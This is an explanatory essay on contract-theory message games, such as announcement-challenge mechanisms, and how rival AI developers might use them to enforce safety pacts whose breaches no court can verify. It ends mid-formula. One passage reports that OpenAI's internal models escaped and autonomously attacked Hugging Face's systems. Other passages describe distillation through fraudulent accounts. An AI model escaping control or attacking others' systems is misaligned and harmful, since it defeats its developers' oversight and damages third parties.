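# Message games that let rival AI developers enforce facts both can see but no court can verify

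## What does it mean for two AI developers to see a breach that no court can confirm?

In contract theory, a branch of economics, a message game (or mechanism) is a set of contract rules that turn the parties' recorded announcements and choices into payments and actions. Economists devised these games for facts that both parties know but neither can prove to the court that would have to enforce the contract. Most of the work dates from the 1980s and 1990s and deals with buyers and sellers, or with companies and the researchers they hire. Competing AI developers could face the same problem if they made safety promises to one another.

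Suppose two developers, A and B, promise each other not to use models above an agreed level of capability internally until agreed safeguards are in place. Such internal use is already a concern. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, relaying a November 2026 report by Axios, describes staff at two leading developers who fear that new internal models are becoming too powerful to use safely. Some months after the promise, A uses such a model for its own research without the safeguards. A's head of safety admits this to her counterpart at B in a private conversation, so B knows, and A knows that B knows. But B has no document or log showing the breach. If B sued, its head of safety would repeat the conversation, A's would deny it, and the judge would have one company's word against the other's.

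The breach in this story is observable but not verifiable, meaning that both parties to the pact know of it but nobody can prove it to the court or arbitrator that enforces the pact. In practice, some facts about a breach are easier to prove than others. A court can order A to hand over its usage logs, which might show whether the model ran. The logs would probably be less help in deciding whether the model exceeded the agreed capability level, or whether a half-finished safeguard counted as being in place. The theory still treats facts as either verifiable or not, because the hard case is the one in which the evidence cannot prove the breach.

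### Why a penalty clause fails

Suppose that breaking the pact is worth $100 million to A, and that its penalty clause requires A to pay B $500 million for a breach. If the court sees the same evidence whether A breaches or complies, it has to rule the same way in both cases. The amounts A can expect to pay in each case, *t*(breach) and *t*(comply), are therefore equal, so the extra cost of breaching, *t*(breach) − *t*(comply), is zero. A is still $100 million better off if it breaches, and raising the penalty to $5 billion would not change that.

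A court can verify that a developer signed a statement about a breach even when it cannot verify the breach. If the pact requires each developer to file signed statements with the arbitrator, nobody can later dispute that B filed the words "A has breached" on a certain day, whether or not the accusation is true. Message games therefore make payments depend on these statements rather than on the breach itself.

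If A must pay whenever B reports a breach, B will always report one, and if A must pay only when it confesses, it will never confess. A slightly better rule has both companies report at the same time and fines both if their reports differ, so a company that lies alone is fined. But if both report the same falsehood, neither gains by switching to the truth alone, so any matching pair of reports is stable, whatever A actually did.

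That last rule brings in a third party, who appears throughout this literature. The arbitrator cannot tell which of two conflicting reports is false, so it needs to make disagreement expensive for both companies. Payments between the two cannot do this, since whatever A loses B gains. The usual remedy is to send the fines to the third party, an outsider, rather than to either company. The economists Hart and Moore, in *Incomplete Contracts and Ownership* (2007), describe a typical arrangement between a buyer and a seller. If the buyer challenges the seller's announcement, the seller pays the third party a large fine. If a test then supports the challenge, the third party passes the fine on to the buyer. If it does not, the buyer also pays the third party a large fine.

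### Reasoning backward from the last move

Message games mostly avoid the problem of matching lies by having the parties move in turn and ending with a choice in which the better option depends on the truth. *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey by Tirole (1999), gives a very small example. A company hires a research unit to find a useful technique. Nobody can describe the technique in advance, but both sides will recognise it when it arrives. They lodge a contract with a court or an arbitrator that requires the unit to describe a technique, which the company then either accepts at a price fixed in advance or rejects and pays nothing. The contract forbids renegotiation and any other trade between the two.

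Say that the useful technique is worth 10 to the company, a useless one is worth 0, and the price is 6. Once the unit has made its discovery, the game is this:

```
Unit describes the useful technique
    Company accepts  ->  unit gets 6, company gets 4
    Company refuses  ->  unit gets 0, company gets 0

Unit describes a useless technique
    Company accepts  ->  unit gets 6, company gets -6
    Company refuses  ->  unit gets 0, company gets 0
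```

Backward induction solves such a game from its last move, which here is the company's. The company gets 4 from accepting the useful technique, −6 from accepting a useless one and 0 from refusing, so it accepts only the useful one. The unit can work this out beforehand. It expects 6 from describing the useful technique and nothing from describing a useless one, so it describes the useful one. Any price between 0 and 10 leads to the same behaviour.

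The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that every player's strategy is best from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. For example, the company might plan to refuse everything, and the unit, expecting this, might describe a useless technique because it will earn nothing either way. Neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker condition. But if the unit did describe the useful technique, the company would lose 4 by refusing it. Subgame perfection rules out plans that rest on threats nobody would carry out when the time came.

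The arbitrator in this game checks what the unit described and whether the company accepted, both of which are on record, but never learns what the technique is worth. The company's choice reveals the value, because the company wants to buy a useful technique at a price of 6 but not a useless one. A safety breach doesn't naturally involve a purchase like this, so a game about A's conduct has to give A some other choice that it would make differently depending on whether it had breached. The Moore-Repullo mechanism, a three-stage game of announcement, challenge and choice, is meant to provide such a choice.

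### How much each side must know about the other

Backward induction also requires players to predict one another's moves. The unit describes the useful technique because it is sure that the company will recognise it. In a longer game, A chooses its first announcement by predicting B's response, which depends on what B expects A to do after that. Doubt about any of these predictions can change the first move. The basic theory removes this doubt by assuming that the fact in question is common knowledge, which means that both parties know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

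The private conversation between the two heads of safety comes close to this, since each saw the other take in what was said. Suppose instead that B had heard about the breach from an engineer who left A to work for B. Both companies would still know of the breach, so it would still be observable. But A might not know that B knew, and if A guessed, B might not know that A had guessed. A's decision whether to own up would then depend partly on its estimate of what B had found out, and the calculation above would no longer hold without changes.

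### Where the distinction came from

Economists took up the distinction to explain why firms own things. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) models two managers who sign a contract and then each put effort into the relationship. Each manager sees the other's effort, but outsiders such as courts cannot verify the effort or the benefit it produces. The later production decisions are also too complicated to specify in advance. Under these assumptions, the first contract can only settle who owns which assets, and the owner then decides whatever the contract left open.

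Their simplest illustration is a publisher and a printer whose contract does not mention a second print run. The owner of the press decides whether the run happens and can charge for agreeing to it. Ownership therefore affects how the two split the gains later, and so how much each is willing to invest at the start. Hart and Moore continued this line of research in 1988. According to Tirole, one of their assumptions was that courts cannot find out who was at fault when a trade fails to take place.

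If message games work, much of this reasoning no longer holds. A contract is incomplete, loosely speaking, when it leaves out things the parties would have liked it to cover, and a standard explanation for why contracts must be incomplete was that some facts are "observable but not verifiable". Parties who can elicit such a fact through announcements do not need to fall back on ownership as a second-best. Tirole summarized two decades of theory as showing that a court's inability to verify a fact is "in general no obstacle" to a contract that depends on it, provided several parties observe the fact. He allowed one important exception, for facts that no longer affect what anyone wants. He also pointed out that economists who used the phrase "observable but not verifiable" were usually assuming, without saying so, that nobody would run a game to elicit the fact.

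Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, made a related complaint, that most papers on incomplete contracts invoked transaction costs without showing how those costs led to the narrow class of contracts the papers studied. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, called the literature's insights about ownership valuable but disputed the theory behind them.

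Hart and Moore, in the other camp, accepted that the challenge game they described has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium and that the seller tells the truth in it. But they found this "troubling" because, if the model described the world accurately, one would expect to see such contracts at least sometimes, and they saw none. This suggested to them that the model was missing something important. The same worry seems fair for A and B. Ordinary businesses have had decades to adopt the device and haven't, so a proof alone is not enough to recommend it.

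### What developers have learned about one another

For any of this to apply, developers must actually find out about each other's conduct. Recent cases show that they do, by several routes.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the programming interface for its Claude models. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI engineers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, to test GPT-5. Anthropic called this a violation of its terms of service, and OpenAI replied that the access served industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements. The companies seem to have disagreed more about whether this was a breach than about what the engineers did. A safety pact with loosely worded terms would invite the same argument.

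Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed the campaigns by matching IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee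 that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Much of Anthropic's evidence consists of records it could show a judge, so these breaches may well be at least partly verifiable in court.

In a third case, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

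In all these cases the conduct left traces on the observer's own systems. A's breach would leave none on B's, because a model running inside A's offices sends nothing to B's servers. B would have to learn of the breach from people, or through access that A had granted. Such access may be growing. OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September 2026 that safety partnerships with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been active for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes a plan that would have given each company deeper access to the other's models. Researchers who work together like this are likely to learn things that both sides know they have learned, which is roughly what the theory assumes. The evidence so far includes no public case in which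 one developer learned of another's unsafe internal use this way.

### Existing pacts and proposals

The closest match to the A and B pact is the accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

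In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Auditors could still matter a good deal to a pact like A and B's, because a court can read an auditor's findings. A and B would no longer need a message game to enforce whatever facts the auditors establish.

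No published pact between AI developers, or proposal for one, appears to use a message game. The three closest proposals take other approaches. *Who's Driving?* (2025) applies mechanism design, the theory of building rules that give people the right incentives, to the race for artificial general intelligence. It offers Nash-equilibrium guarantees and would replace voluntary compliance with incentives that rest on cryptography and inspectable software. *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race* says a direct deal between two developers would require, among other things, a system for each to verify the other's compliance without an outside arbiter, and judges such deals currently unprofitable. *Law-Following AI 3* sketches an illustrative agreement that sets competition law aside and includes an inspection process designed to be unusable for industrial espionage.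 All three depend on somebody being able to check the facts directly, but B already knows the facts and cannot get anyone else to confirm them.

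## How can a game of announcements and challenges make two parties tell the truth?

A rule that fines two parties when their reports differ still lets them agree on a lie. For example, a seller owns a good that is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both of them can see the quality, but no court can. They want to trade in either case, at a price equal to the good's true value to the buyer. Their contract requires each of them to report "high" or "low" at the same time. If both report "high", the buyer pays 14, and if both report "low", the buyer pays 10. If the reports differ, there is no sale and each pays a fine of 9 to a third party.

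If the quality is high and both report "low", the buyer gains 4 and the seller gets 10, whereas she would pay a fine of 9 if she alone reported "high". If the quality is low and both report "high", the buyer overpays by 4, which is still better than paying a fine of 9 for reporting "low" alone.

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, doubted that people would settle on the truth just because it is the obvious thing to say, since some false report may leave all the parties better off. In their example, a manager relies on a team of employees to report their working conditions. If one equilibrium lets the employees shirk, they will presumably choose it. Two AI developers who would both rather keep breaches quiet would be in much the same position.

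### The limits of a single round

A different one-round game might do better, for instance one that lets the parties send richer messages than "high" or "low". Eric Maskin worked out the limits of one-round games in the 1970s, and his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (Maskin 2007), explains them. A rule names an outcome for each possible state of the world, such as "trade at 14 if the quality is high". A game implements the rule if, in every state, all of the game's equilibria lead to the outcome that the rule names. Maskin proved that a one-round game can implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule has a property called Maskin monotonicity.

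In words, take the outcome that the rule names in one state, and move to another state. If that outcome has not fallen in any party's ranking relative to any other outcome, the rule must name it in the new state as well. Formally, write *f*(θ) for the outcome that the rule names in state θ, and u_i(a, θ) for party i's utility from outcome a in that state. The rule is monotonic if the following holds for every pair of states θ and θ′:

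```
If    a = f(θ)
and   u_i(a, θ) ≥ u_i(b, θ)  implies  u_i(a, θ′) ≥ u_i(b, θ′)
      for every party i and every outcome b,
then  a = f(θ′).
```

To prove this, suppose that a pair of messages is a Nash equilibrium in state θ and leads to outcome a. Each party could reach certain other outcomes by changing only its own message, but in θ it prefers none of them to a. If a does not fall in either party's ranking from θ to θ′, neither party prefers any of those outcomes to a in θ′ either. The same messages are therefore an equilibrium in θ′ and still lead to a, even if the rule names a different outcome for θ′.

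The buyer and seller's rule is not monotonic. When the quality goes from low to high, the good becomes worth 4 more to the buyer. The outcome "buy at 10" delivers the good for certain, so it gains the full 4, and no other outcome can gain more. It therefore falls behind nothing in the buyer's ranking, and the seller, who cares only about money here, ranks everything as before. Monotonicity would require the price to stay at 10, but the rule raises it to 14. The rule violates monotonicity only in this direction. When the quality goes from high to low, "buy at 14" falls behind not buying, so a simple right to walk away would prevent a false report of "high". The buyer wants to report "low" falsely, and that lie is hard to prevent.

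Rules that charge people according to what something is worth to them generally have this flaw. In Moore and Repullo's example, every household values a bridge at 1, until one household's valuation rises to 100. The bridge is worth building in both cases, and nobody finds the original deal any less attractive, so a monotonic rule cannot charge that household more.

With three or more parties, a one-round game can implement any monotonic rule that meets one further, usually mild, condition. In their handbook survey *Implementation Theory*, Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) explain why two parties are harder. If one of three parties contradicts a report the other two share, that party stands out, but when two parties contradict each other, nobody can tell which one is not telling the truth. Moore and Repullo (1990), in *Nash Implementation*, found the exact condition a rule must meet with two parties,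 a case they called the leading one for applications to contracts.

### The same sale with a challenge

Moore and Repullo's 1988 paper got round the restriction by letting the parties move in turn. Hart and Moore later built a small example on this plan, and Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through it. The good is again worth 14 or 10, but now only the buyer announces its quality:

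```
Buyer announces "high"  ->  buyer pays 14 and gets the good
Buyer announces "low"
    Seller lets it stand  ->  buyer pays 10 and gets the good
    Seller challenges     ->  buyer pays a fine of 9 to the third party, then:
        buys at 6  ->  third party passes the 9 on to the seller
        refuses    ->  seller pays 9 to the third party as well,
                       and each side gets the good with probability 1/2
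```

Each way of playing the game leaves the two with these payoffs, the buyer's first:

| Course of play | Quality high (14) | Quality low (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces "high" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| Buyer announces "low", no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Challenge, buyer buys at 6 | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

When the good is high quality, we can work backward from the last move. By then the buyer has announced "low", the seller has challenged him, and he owes the fine of 9 whatever he does next. Buying at 6 gives him 14 − 6 = 8, while refusing gives him a 50% chance of getting a good worth 14, which is worth 7, so he buys. The seller foresees this and challenges, because a challenge will bring her the fine of 9 plus the price of 6, or 15, against 10 if she keeps quiet. The buyer foresees the challenge, so he announces "high", which will leave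 him with 14 − 14 = 0, whereas lying will leave him with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1.

Suppose the quality is low and the buyer has said so. If the seller challenges him, he can buy the good for a gain of 10 − 6 = 4, or refuse and have a 50% chance of getting it, which is worth 5 on average, so he refuses. The seller then pays 9 and has a 50% chance of keeping the good. Aghion and colleagues put her payoff at 5 − 9 = −4, which assumes the good is also worth 10 to her. If she has no use for it, she ends up with −9. Both are far below the 10 she gets by letting the announcement stand, so she doesn't challenge. The buyer therefore ends with 0 if he announces "low", whereas he would lose 4 by announcing "high".

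The buyer's old lie about the high-quality good is still possible in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose he plans to announce "low" and then to refuse the good if the seller challenges him. If she believes this, she won't challenge him, because a challenge would leave her with −2. This equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because once challenged, the buyer would get 8 by accepting the good and only 7 by refusing it. But an angry buyer might give up 1 to leave the seller with −2 instead of 15, and experiments are needed to show whether real people would do so.

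A buyer who values the good at *v* prefers buying it at price *p* to an even chance of getting it free if *v* − *p* is more than *v*/2, that is, if *v* is more than 2*p*. At a price of 6, the dividing line is 12, which falls between the two possible values. Any price between 5 and 7 would separate them. The fine has to be more than 8, because a liar who gets the good at 6 is 8 ahead before paying it. This is over twice the 4 he stood to gain from the lie, because the fine must cancel his gain from buying at the test's low price.

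### The mechanism in general

Moore and Repullo's general version of this game covers any joint decision that comes with payments. Party 1's utility is u1(d, θ1) − t1, where d is the decision, t1 is what party 1 pays and θ1 stands for a fact about party 1 that both parties know. Party 2's utility is u2(d, θ2) + t2, where t2 is what party 2 receives. The game has two phases, and the first is about θ1:

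1. Party 1 announces a value for its fact, say θ.
2. Party 2 either agrees, which ends the phase, or challenges by announcing a different value, φ.
3. After a challenge, party 1 faces the test choice. It must pick one of two packages, {x, tx + Δ} or {y, ty + Δ}. Here x and y are decisions, tx and ty are payments and Δ is a large fine.

Whoever writes the contract has to choose the packages so that both of these inequalities hold:

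```
u1(x, θ) − tx  >  u1(y, θ) − ty     if θ is true, party 1 prefers x
u1(x, φ) − tx  <  u1(y, φ) − ty     if φ is true, party 1 prefers y
```

The fine Δ does not appear in the inequalities because party 1 pays it whichever package it picks. It therefore cannot sway the choice, which depends only on whether θ or φ is true. Party 1's pick then settles who pays what:

| Party 1 picks | Party 1 pays | Party 2 receives | Third party keeps |
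|---|---|---|---|
| x, so the challenge fails | tx + Δ | tx − Δ | 2Δ |
| y, so the challenge succeeds | ty + Δ | ty + Δ | nothing |

The game ends there. If party 2 agreed at the second step, the roles switch. Party 2 announces θ2, and if party 1 challenges it, party 2 faces its own test choice. If nobody challenges in either phase, the parties carry out the decision and payments that the rule specifies for the two facts they announced.

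If Δ is large enough, the same argument applies as for the buyer. A party that has lied will pick y when challenged, which costs it more than it could have gained from the lie. The other party will challenge because it will collect ty + Δ. A truthful party would pick x if challenged, which would cost the challenger Δ, so nobody challenges it.

The sale is a special case. The buyer is party 1, θ is 10 and φ is 14. Package x is a 50% chance of getting the good, with tx = 0, and package y is the good itself, with ty = 6. The fine Δ is 9. The buyer gets 5 from x and 4 from y if the good is worth 10, and 7 from x and 8 from y if it is worth 14. The sale needs no second phase because there is no fact about the seller to find out.

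A truthful party that faces a challenge still pays the fine. In the sale, an honest buyer whom the seller wrongly challenges ends up with −4 rather than 0, and nobody compensates him. The mechanism protects him only by making false challenges expensive for the seller. This would be weak protection against an accuser who wanted to harm him for its own sake, as a business rival might.

### Finding a test choice

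The two inequalities describe a preference reversal, in which party 1 ranks the packages one way if its announcement is true and the other way if the challenge is true. A game in stages can do more than a single round because this reversal can be between any two outcomes the contract can enforce. Monotonicity fails in the sale because "buy at 10", the outcome the rule assigns to a low-quality good, does not fall in the buyer's ranking when the quality is high instead. The test choice uses two other outcomes, buying at 6 and the even chance, which never occur under the contract if everyone tells the truth.

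A suitable pair can be hard to find. Moore and Repullo consider two partners in a project whose returns only they can observe. The partners want to share the risk by having one pay the other an amount that depends on the returns. Both want more money however the project turns out, so a choice between two fixed sums would not reveal the returns. A choice between two gambles can, because Moore and Repullo assume that the partners, as people usually do, become more willing to gamble as they get richer. The gambles can then be chosen so that a partner prefers one if the project has done well and the other if it has done badly.

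No such pair exists for a fact that changes nobody's ranking of outcomes, the exception Tirole allowed. Maskin and Sjostrom write that in any game of this family, a rule can name different outcomes in two states only if some party ranks some pair of outcomes differently in those states. A safety breach that is already over may well change nobody's ranking.

Maskin and Sjostrom also describe a shorter, two-stage game that repairs the simple reporting scheme. Both parties report the state at the same time, and if they agree, they get the outcome the rule assigns to that state. If they disagree, one party becomes the "test agent" and chooses between two packages. The test agent is a party who would prefer a different package in each of the two reported states. The test agent pays a fine either way, while the other party receives a bonus if the choice matches its report and pays a fine if it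 does not. The buyer and seller can no longer settle on "low" for a high-quality good, because the seller would gain by switching to "high". The buyer's choice would then confirm the seller's report and earn her the bonus.

### What Moore and Repullo proved

The three-step game implements any rule if the parties' utilities take the form above, money can pass freely between them, and the utilities at stake are bounded. Moore and Repullo require only, roughly, that the contract can reward one party well enough by penalizing the other, so money does not have to be worth the same to everyone.

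Their more general theorems concern what they call economic environments. These have at least one freely divisible good that everybody wants more of, such as money, and meet a few milder conditions. With three or more parties, a game of at most three stages can implement any rule in such a setting. With two parties, there must also be an outcome bad enough for both to serve as a punishment when their reports conflict. Throwing away a large amount of money would normally be enough.

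One application is a supply contract in which both firms learn the supplier's costs but no outsider does. To share the risk properly, the firms may need different prices under two cost conditions that call for the same quantity. That makes the best contract non-monotonic, so no one-round game can implement it, but a game in stages can. The bad outcome here is an order to produce so much that both firms suffer.

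The games in these general proofs are unwieldy. Everyone moves at once at each stage, and in some branches whoever names the largest whole number picks the outcome. Moore and Repullo said they were showing "what is possible, not what is realistic". The practical case for message games therefore rests mostly on the simple version with announcements, challenges and fines. Moore and Repullo thought this version had an advantage because people who take turns can see fairly easily what the other side will do next.

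The simple version becomes easier to use when more than two parties sign. Each party then needs only one other signatory who knows its fact and acts as its challenger. Moore and Repullo called this result "strong and surprising". The fines from a failed challenge can also go to a signatory who is not involved in the dispute, so no money leaves the group. In a safety pact among five developers, it would be enough for B alone to know what A had done, and the other three could receive the fines.

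*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, still reports that these mechanisms can implement almost any rule when the parties share common knowledge of the facts. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) notes that nobody has yet found the exact conditions under which games in stages work for two parties. This gap probably matters little to A and B, since a contract with large money payments already meets the conditions that Moore and Repullo showed to be sufficient. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) points out that when a rule allows several outcomes in the same state, the general mechanism does not stop the parties from failing to agree on which one to announce. A pact could avoid this by naming exactly one remedy for each kind of breach.

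### What the proof takes for granted

The argument for the simple mechanism depends on five assumptions, and the sale shows what each of them does.

- The fact is common knowledge. The seller challenges a false "low" because she is certain that the good is worth 14 and that the buyer knows it. Aghion and colleagues showed that arbitrarily small doubts on this point can be enough to undo truth-telling.
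- The parties can pay large sums. The fine has to outweigh anything a party could gain by lying, and the party has to have the money. If the buyer could pay no more than 7, lying would leave him with 14 − 7 − 6 = 1 even after a successful challenge, and he would lie.
- There is a preference reversal for every pair of states that the contract needs to tell apart.
- Nobody renegotiates. A failed challenge sends 18 to the third party, and the coin toss may leave the good with a seller who has no use for it. The buyer and seller would both gain by tearing up the contract at that point and splitting what they had saved. Maskin and Sjostrom note that mechanisms that rely on bad outcomes of this sort stop working if the parties can renegotiate them.
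- Both parties are rational, and this is common knowledge too. It isn't enough for the buyer to take the better option in the test. The seller has to be confident that he will, and the buyer has to be confident that she is.

The payoffs determine how much confidence the last assumption requires. If the buyer has lied about a high-quality good and the seller challenges him, she gains 5 if he then buys at 6 and loses 12 if he refuses. Challenging is worthwhile for her only if she is at least 71 percent sure that he will buy. The buyer gains 4 from a lie that goes unchallenged and loses 1 from a lie that she challenges, so he has reason to be honest only if he thinks the chance of a challenge is above 80 percent.

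A larger fine makes both lying and honesty riskier. At a fine of 100, even a 5 percent chance of a challenge is enough to keep the buyer from lying. But suppose the good is of low quality and the buyer sees a 5 percent chance that the seller will challenge him anyway, by mistake or out of malice. Telling the truth then costs him 4.75 on average, so he does better to falsely announce "high" and overpay by 4.

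## Must the parties foresee what a breach will look like?

The buyer and seller in the sale knew when they signed that the good would be worth either 14 or 10. Two AI developers would know less when they sign. Their pact might run for years, and the training methods that will make a future model dangerous may not exist yet, nor the safeguards that will contain it. If the pact lists today's safeguards, A could later comply with the whole list and still run something reckless. If it requires "adequate" safeguards instead, the arbitrator will have to judge what is adequate, with no better evidence than before.

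*Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) models events that people understand well but find prohibitively difficult to describe in advance. Economists had long used this difficulty to explain why contracts leave things out. Maskin and Tirole disputed that explanation in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that people care about the future because it affects their payoffs, so they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them. A party might lie about the details, but a message game can deal with such lies.

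Their smallest example works like the research unit's contract, in which the unit described its technique only after finding it. A seller describes a good, and the buyer either takes it for *v*, its full value if it is the "relevant good", or refuses it and pays nothing. At that price the seller gets the whole gain from the trade, but the two can divide it however they like through a payment at signing.

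### Writing the contract in payoffs

In the general model, the parties sign a contract at date 0. At date 1, each makes an investment that no court can verify. At date 2, both learn the state of the world and must then carry out some action. A state consists of the possible actions and each party's payoff from each one. If the parties can describe all the states, a complete contract names an action for every state.

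When they can't, Maskin and Tirole have them number the actions. A state then has three parts:

```
X               the physical actions that turn out to be possible
v = (v1, v2)    what each party gets from option 1, option 2, ... and from money
σ               the deciphering key: σ(k) is the physical action behind option k
```

At date 0 the parties know nothing about X or σ, but they know which payoff functions *v* are possible and how likely each one is. A number-based contract *f* assigns an option *k* and a payment *y* to every possible *v*, so *f*(*v*) = (*k*, *y*).

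Suppose that A expects to build a powerful new model, and the pact has to settle how A may run it. The companies expect a choice of two safeguards. They call these option 1 and option 2, because they know nothing else about them. They can always fall back on leaving the model off, which is worth 0 to both. B stands to lose from an accident at A that would damage the whole industry. In millions of dollars, the companies think that one of two cases will come about:

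| Case | Option 1: A, B | Option 2: A, B | The pact prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90, −20 | 60, −10 | option 1, and A pays B 55 |
| Risky | 90, −60 | 60, −10 | option 2, and A pays B 35 |

Under the pact, the companies choose the option with the larger total and split the gain equally, so each ends up with 35 in the mild case and 25 in the risky one. Suppose the risky case occurs, and option 1 turns out to be a light safeguard and option 2 a heavy one, both of kinds nobody had imagined at the signing. The deciphering key is then σ(1) = light and σ(2) = heavy, and A should run the model under the heavy safeguard and pay B 35.

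Maskin and Tirole compare this with Kenneth Arrow's 1953 result that traders don't need a separate market for every good in every contingency. They can trade securities that pay out money in different contingencies and buy the goods afterwards.

### Keeping A honest about the details

Both companies now know the case and the key, but the arbitrator knows neither. The pact can be worded as "carry out the action that A proposed" but not as "carry out the action with the better safeguard", because the second wording requires a description of the action.

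Maskin and Tirole first solve this for parties who can pay fines of any size and whose payoffs are the value of the action plus money. A announces a list of the possible actions, the payoff functions and the key. If B accepts, the arbitrator looks up those payoffs in the pact, uses the key to find the action and orders it. If B challenges, A pays B a large penalty P, and the next step depends on which part of the announcement B disputes.

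B may dispute the list. If B produces a feasible safeguard that A left out, or shows that a listed one is infeasible, B wins and the model stays off.

A could also lie about the key, and pass off the light safeguard as option 2. If B let this stand, A would run the model under the light safeguard for a payment of 35. It would end up with 55 instead of 25, and B would lose 25. But A has now in effect stated that the light safeguard is worth only 60 to it. B can test that by naming an extra amount, say 10, and giving A this choice:

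```
(a)  run the model under the light safeguard, with no further payment
(b)  leave the model off and receive 60 + 10 = 70 from B
```

If the light safeguard were worth 60 to A, as A claimed, A would pick (b) and take the 70, and B would owe a third party 2P. It is in fact worth 90, so A picks (a) and the challenge succeeds. A is left with 90 − P, which is worse than the 25 it gets from honesty if P is more than 65. B gets P − 60, which is better than losing 25 if P is more than 35. When B thinks A has overstated a value, B names a negative amount instead, and the challenge then succeeds if A picks (b) and fails if A picks (a).

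Or A could understate B's losses by announcing the mild case. It would run the model under the light safeguard, pay 55 and keep 35, while B would lose 5. B can reply by announcing that its payoffs are those of the risky case. This time B has to pass P on to the third party, so it can't make the accusation just to collect the penalty. If A doesn't challenge B's figures, the pact's outcome for the risky case goes ahead and B gets its 25. If A thinks B is exaggerating, it can challenge them. B then pays A a penalty of P and faces its own test, such as choosing between accepting the light safeguard and paying 40 to have the model left off. B would pay the 40 if it stood to lose 60 under the light safeguard, but not if it stood to lose only 20.

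The arbitrator never has to value anything in this game, but it must recognise a safeguard once somebody has described it and check whether A has put it in place. Maskin and Tirole assume that a court can verify the action at date 2. This is a demanding assumption for A and B, whose problem arose partly because a court might not be able to tell whether a half-finished safeguard counts. The arbitrator could probably check a payment, or an order to leave a model off, more easily.

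### The irrelevance theorem

Theorem 1 in Maskin and Tirole does not require unlimited fines or such simple payoffs. It concerns a complete contract, which parties could write if they could describe every state and a court could verify which one occurred. If that contract is Pareto-optimal (no other outcome would help one party without hurting the other) and welfare-neutral (a condition explained below), then parties who cannot describe the states can obtain the same utilities in subgame-perfect equilibrium.

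The result also requires two technical assumptions. The parties must be able to describe in advance a fallback that is always feasible and that both like less than what the contract gives them. The contract must also leave room to transfer a little more money in either direction.

The proof builds on Moore and Repullo's theorem. By date 2 the parties know the list X, and for a known list the older theory supplies a mechanism that delivers the right payoffs. The contract therefore requires A to propose both a list and a mechanism. If B accepts, they play the mechanism. B can instead challenge, either by producing a missing or infeasible action or by proving that the mechanism has an equilibrium with the wrong payoffs. The second kind of challenge is a mathematical proof, so the court can follow it without knowing the state.

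If the challenge succeeds, B may name any outcome it likes, and if it fails, both get a bad one. Because the contract is Pareto-optimal, B can gain from naming its own outcome only by making A worse off. A therefore makes a true proposal, and B gains nothing by challenging it.

The theorem matters most for the investments at date 1. Maskin works through a case in which agent 1's research spending e1 raises the value *v* of a good to agent 2, while agent 2's spending e2 on an input lowers agent 1's production cost *c*. Nobody can describe the good or the input beforehand. At date 2 each agent announces the figure that it would like to misstate: agent 1 its cost, and agent 2 its value. Each can challenge the other as in the earlier games. If there is no challenge, the price is *v* + *c* + *k*, where *k* is a constant that they fix at the signing. Their payoffs are then:

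```
Agent 1:  (v + c + k) − c − e1  =  v + k − e1
Agent 2:  v − (v + c + k) − e2  =  −c − k − e2
```

Each agent receives the full benefit of what it does for the other, so each invests the efficient amount. For example, if *v* is 100, *c* is 30, and the agents spend 20 and 10, setting *k* to −60 makes the price 70 and leaves each with 20.

Maskin informally summarizes the theorem as meaning that agents should not care that they can't describe the states. In a footnote he admits that this is "putting the claim too strongly", since the result fails when its hypotheses don't hold. He adds that even when the theorem holds, the parties may do worse than they would under a fully contingent contract, because a court cannot verify everything.

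### When two states look the same to the parties

The hypothesis most likely to fail is welfare-neutrality. Two states θ and θ′ are equivalent if the actions in one pair off with the actions in the other so that each party has the same preferences in both. In symbols, with π(x) as the partner of action x:

```
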